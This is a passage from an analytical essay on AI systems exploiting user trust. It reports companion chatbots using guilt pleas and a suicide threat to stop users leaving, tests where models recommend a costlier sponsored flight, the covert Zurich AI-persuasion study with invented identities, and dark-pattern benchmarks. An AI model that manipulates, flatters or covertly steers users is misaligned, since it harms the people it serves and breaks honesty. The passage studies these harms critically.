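In another of the farewell study's experiments, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. This suggests that the hint works through curiosity and that people don't need to trust the companion first. The pleas may be different. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might have more effect on someone who has become close to a companion, and fifteen minutes with Jessie is too short for anyone to become very close.

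### People who have known a companion for longer

Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas and others analyzed 54,861 posts in Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, and OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT in August 2025 with one that many users found colder. In the 30 days after each change, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. People who post in such forums are probably more attached than most users, and the researchers classified the words in posts rather than diagnosing anyone.

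A user's attachment alone doesn't create an obligation, but Replika's makers also advertised it as "The AI companion who cares". Someone who signed up in response could reasonably expect the companion not to work against her.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her wonder whether she should. A man told his ChatGPT-based companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another woman suspected that some of her companion's messages were partly the platform's attempt to keep her chatting, but she still thought he might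 need her company.

Like Mark's threat to hurt himself if his wife won't eat his lunch, these replies can work even if the user recognizes the manipulation. In one case, a woman tried to end a relationship with a Character.AI companion and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship.

A user had based that companion on a mentally ill character from a book the woman hadn't read. It may have threatened suicide because that fit the role, not because anyone at the company wanted to keep her as a user. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but interviews and chat logs from users can't show what the designers intended, and a sample of sixteen volunteers can't show how common such behaviour is.

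De Freitas and colleagues are more cautious about intention. They leave open whether the manipulative farewells come from the training objective, developers' instructions or some unplanned effect of training, and whether designers know how often they occur. Flourish shows that a company can offer a companion without these farewells, but it differs from the other companies in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the others chose to include them.

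A Replika spokesperson told *Wired* in 2025 that the company designs its companion to let people log off easily, and that it sometimes encourages them to take breaks. Character.AI said it hadn't reviewed the study. Whatever the companies knew when the researchers collected the replies, they can now read the results and check their own apps. A company that finds the same tactics and keeps them would be in the same position as the managers who learned what Ana's assistant was doing and let it continue.

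### Sponsored answers

A user can see a companion chatbot's pleas for her to stay, but a recommendation that a lender has paid for may look just like any other answer.

*Ads that Talk Back*, first released in 2024, tested personalised advertising inside a chatbot's answers. When asked about its drawbacks, 39 participants mentioned biased sponsored answers and 26 mentioned manipulation. Twenty-two participants trusted the chatbot less because of the ads, while 120 tended to trust it because it was accurate and helpful. People who object to such ads may still fail to notice them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how much people like chatbot advertising, cites research in which users often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed ads to those without ads.

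*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people in which more than a third of the written comments raised concerns about trust or objectivity. One respondent feared that people would miss hidden advertisements because they trust AI. The survey was small and concerned an imagined future, but the respondent describes how trust could be used to manipulate people.

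What people count as hidden sponsorship varies. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that interviewees were wary of assistants that might favour advertisers' links, but were much less worried about a Microsoft assistant favouring Microsoft's. They seem to have expected a company to recommend itself. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't help a user identify which answers Microsoft's interests have affected.

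Other researchers have asked whether a model would go along with a company that wanted to steer users. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that most of the 23 leading models tested recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their instructions gently encouraged it. Repeating the experiments on twelve models gave a similar result on the main measure. The paper also examines ways an ordinary user could avoid the sponsored recommendation. The most effective one cut the rate of such recommendations by a factor of about 47, averaged over ten openly available models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. A short request for a table can be enough to avoid the sponsored recommendation.

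That remedy is easy, but a person who trusts her assistant is unlikely to think of it. If Ana had asked for a table of the lenders and their costs, the sponsor's loan might have looked much less attractive.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments designed to measure whether people would still choose the same product if they knew about the sponsorship. Participants chose a product, learned that some were sponsored, and then chose again. The researchers separated the placement of sponsored products from active persuasion by the chatbot. They also included one version in which the chatbot had to conceal its intent and another with a warning and a label. Someone who changes her mind after learning of the sponsorship has some reason to object to how the chatbot influenced her first choice, and even someone who doesn't may object that nobody told her.

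These experiments show that it would be technically easy for a company to secretly sell its assistant's recommendations and that many users might not notice, but none shows that a company has done so.

### What the companies have promised

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, it said that ads would not influence the answers and that it would label them and keep them separate. It also said that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, show ads to people under 18, or place ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. In February, Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of advertising, that advertisers would not influence its answers, and that the company would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider.

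An advertisement that follows these rules is like the labelled recommendation in variant 2 of Ana's case. But once a company has promised that advertisers don't influence its answers, people have less reason to check. If it then lets a sponsor affect an answer, the breach of trust is more serious because the company invited people to rely on that promise. An individual user would have difficulty discovering this, because she can see whether an ad is labelled but not why the answer above it recommends one hotel over another.

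Suggestions that merely look sponsored can draw complaints. In December 2025, some ChatGPT users, including paying subscribers, complained that the assistant had suggested shopping or fitness apps in unrelated conversations. OpenAI staff said these weren't advertisements and nobody had paid for them. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, nevertheless conceded that it had fallen short, and OpenAI switched the suggestions off. If nobody had paid, OpenAI hadn't secretly worked for a sponsor, but users had no way of telling, and some had been relying on the assistant to bring things up only when they were relevant.

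### The fake friend

In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Jacob Erickson uses "fake friend" to mean an AI system that appears supportive while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's. Users trust the system because it seems to be helping them, and their trust gives whoever controls the system power over them. Erickson thinks this power can be used for covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging and surveillance, and he considers both technical and structural remedies.

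This has much in common with Schneier's description of assistants as double agents. Erickson's list is useful because it includes things that a label on an advertisement wouldn't prevent. A system could carry no advertising at all and still steer people towards a political party, or collect their confidences for later use. (The second could be treachery before anyone had used the information.)

A conflict of goals alone doesn't make an adviser a fake friend. A plumber wants more money for a job and his customer wants to pay less, but he can still advise her honestly about her boiler. He becomes a fake friend if he lets his own interest distort the advice he agreed to give and hides this from her. Likewise, a company can want Ana's subscription and still have its assistant give her good advice. The assistant becomes a fake friend if it gives her worse advice to serve the company while presenting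 it as help.

The danger needn't depend on warmth, though the word "friend" may also suggest that it does. Someone who dislikes chatty software can still trust a brisk, accurate assistant and follow its secretly sponsored advice. Warmth probably matters more in companion apps, where affection keeps people talking. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which cites Erickson, discusses designing assistants as digital fiduciaries, an idea close to Schneier's and Balkin's.

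### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

In the cases so far, people knew they were dealing with a company's software, but users of Change My View, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, thought they were talking to one another. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The rules ban bots and require members to disclose any use of AI in their comments.

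Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. The researchers checked the comments before posting them. In some, the supposed author was a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. To personalise some replies, the researchers had another model guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from his or her posting history. They also falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent.

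According to a draft of the results, the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. That figure has not been peer reviewed, because the researchers decided not to publish after the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university.

Here members mainly trusted one another, under rules that the moderators had made and tried to enforce. No one had met the supposed counsellor, but anyone who posts in the forum accepts its rules by doing so, just as a stranger who gives directions accepts a small responsibility to tell the truth. The researchers accepted the rules in this sense, although they meant to break them. Members also relied on the moderators to keep undisclosed bots out, but the moderators didn't breach anyone's trust, since the researchers had deceived them too by hiding what they were doing.

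The false identities were plainly deceptive. A forum member who wants to hear arguments against her opinion has invited persuasion, but not invented testimony. If a survivor of abuse tells her that she has misunderstood what survivors want, she has reason to take his word for it, but only if he exists. This part of the influence worked through trust. Other comments may have contained only good arguments, which would be equally good whoever wrote them. The draft can't show how much of the persuasion came from trust and how much from argument, because the experiment had no version with labelled AI comments.

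The researchers deliberately tried to change people's minds, concealed the AI, and allowed the false biographies. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, since others could use the same methods for worse purposes. The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher and said it would review such studies more strictly. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally, and threatened legal action.

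The researchers' defence resembles the doctor's reason for exaggerating the dangers of smoking. Their aim may well have been good, and the results might have helped platforms detect covert persuasion. But the people they deceived had come to talk to other people, and nobody had asked them whether they would accept being lied to by strangers for research.

### Testing models for dark patterns

These cases came to light because someone published a study or examined particular apps. A benchmark, which runs the same tests on many models, might reveal manipulation more systematically. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns, which are designs that lead people to do things they didn't intend, often for the company's profit. The researchers wrote example prompts likely to bring out each kind of dark pattern, then used language models to produce more, ending up with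 660. They gave each prompt once to 14 models and had three other models judge the answers.

These are the six categories, with the average share of answers in which the judges found each one:

- Changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised or reworded: 79%
- Trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is: 77%
- Producing harmful content, such as misinformation: 55%
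- Presenting itself as a person or as having feelings: 35%
- Favouring its developer or the developer's products: 29%
- Sycophancy, meaning dishonest agreement with the user: 13%

The overall average was 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%. The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't mean that chatbots manipulate people in half of their conversations. Kran and colleagues say they expected models to show some of the behaviour when prompted this way.

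Some of the categories also include things that aren't manipulation. A model that writes fake news at a user's request is helping that user, not manipulating them. A summary that changes a text's meaning because the model misunderstood it is a competence violation. The paper's abstract says that some models "are explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but a model's answers alone can't show that this was designed, because the model might have picked up the praise from its training data.

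Using models as judges is another weakness. The researchers used three partly to reduce bias, and the judges' comparisons of model families mostly matched. But the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did. The researchers also tested models without the private instructions that companies add to their products, which could make a well-behaved model manipulative, or the reverse. All 14 models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

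Later benchmarks address some of these problems. *INTIMA* (2025), by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite, tests companionship behaviour with 368 prompts based on what users report about their emotional ties to chatbots. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. HumaneBench, released the same year by the group Building Humane Technology, tests models under different instructions. Most behaved harmfully when told to disregard users' wellbeing. This result is more useful to users because it shows how much an assistant's behaviour may depend on the company running it. Michal Luria, who co-wrote a taxonomy of dark patterns in chatbots, takes a broader view in an interview by Karpas, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026). She says dark patterns include any interaction that nudges users in a direction that puts the company's interests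 first. That would cover a clearly labelled button offering a paid upgrade, so it works better as a guide to where to look for manipulation than as a definition of it.

A benchmark of single replies also can't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot. To learn that, researchers would need to follow real users over months and find out what the company had led them to expect.

### The four questions, case by case

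| Case | Was trust established? | Was the influence manipulative? | Was it deliberate, and by whom? | Was trust the means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's mood experiment | Disputed: users relied on the feed, but it is unclear what Facebook had undertaken | Yes, on most accounts | Yes, by the researchers | Partly |
| Companion apps' replies to a goodbye | Probably, for long-term users whom the company invited to trust the companion | Often, though the hint is a doubtful case | Unknown | Not needed for the hint; unknown for pleas to long-term users |
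| Labelled advertising kept separate from an assistant's answers | Yes, if users rely on a promise of independent answers | No, if the label is clear and the promise is kept | The company openly intends to advertise | No |
| Secretly sponsored answers | Depends on what the company has promised | Yes | Yes, in the tests; unknown whether any company does it | Probably, since trusting users have less reason to compare |
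| AI comments on Change My View | Yes, in fellow members and under the forum's rules | Yes, where the comments used false identities | Yes, by the Zurich researchers | Yes, for invented testimony; unknown for the other arguments |
| Behaviour found by DarkBench | Not tested | In some categories | Unknown | Not tested |
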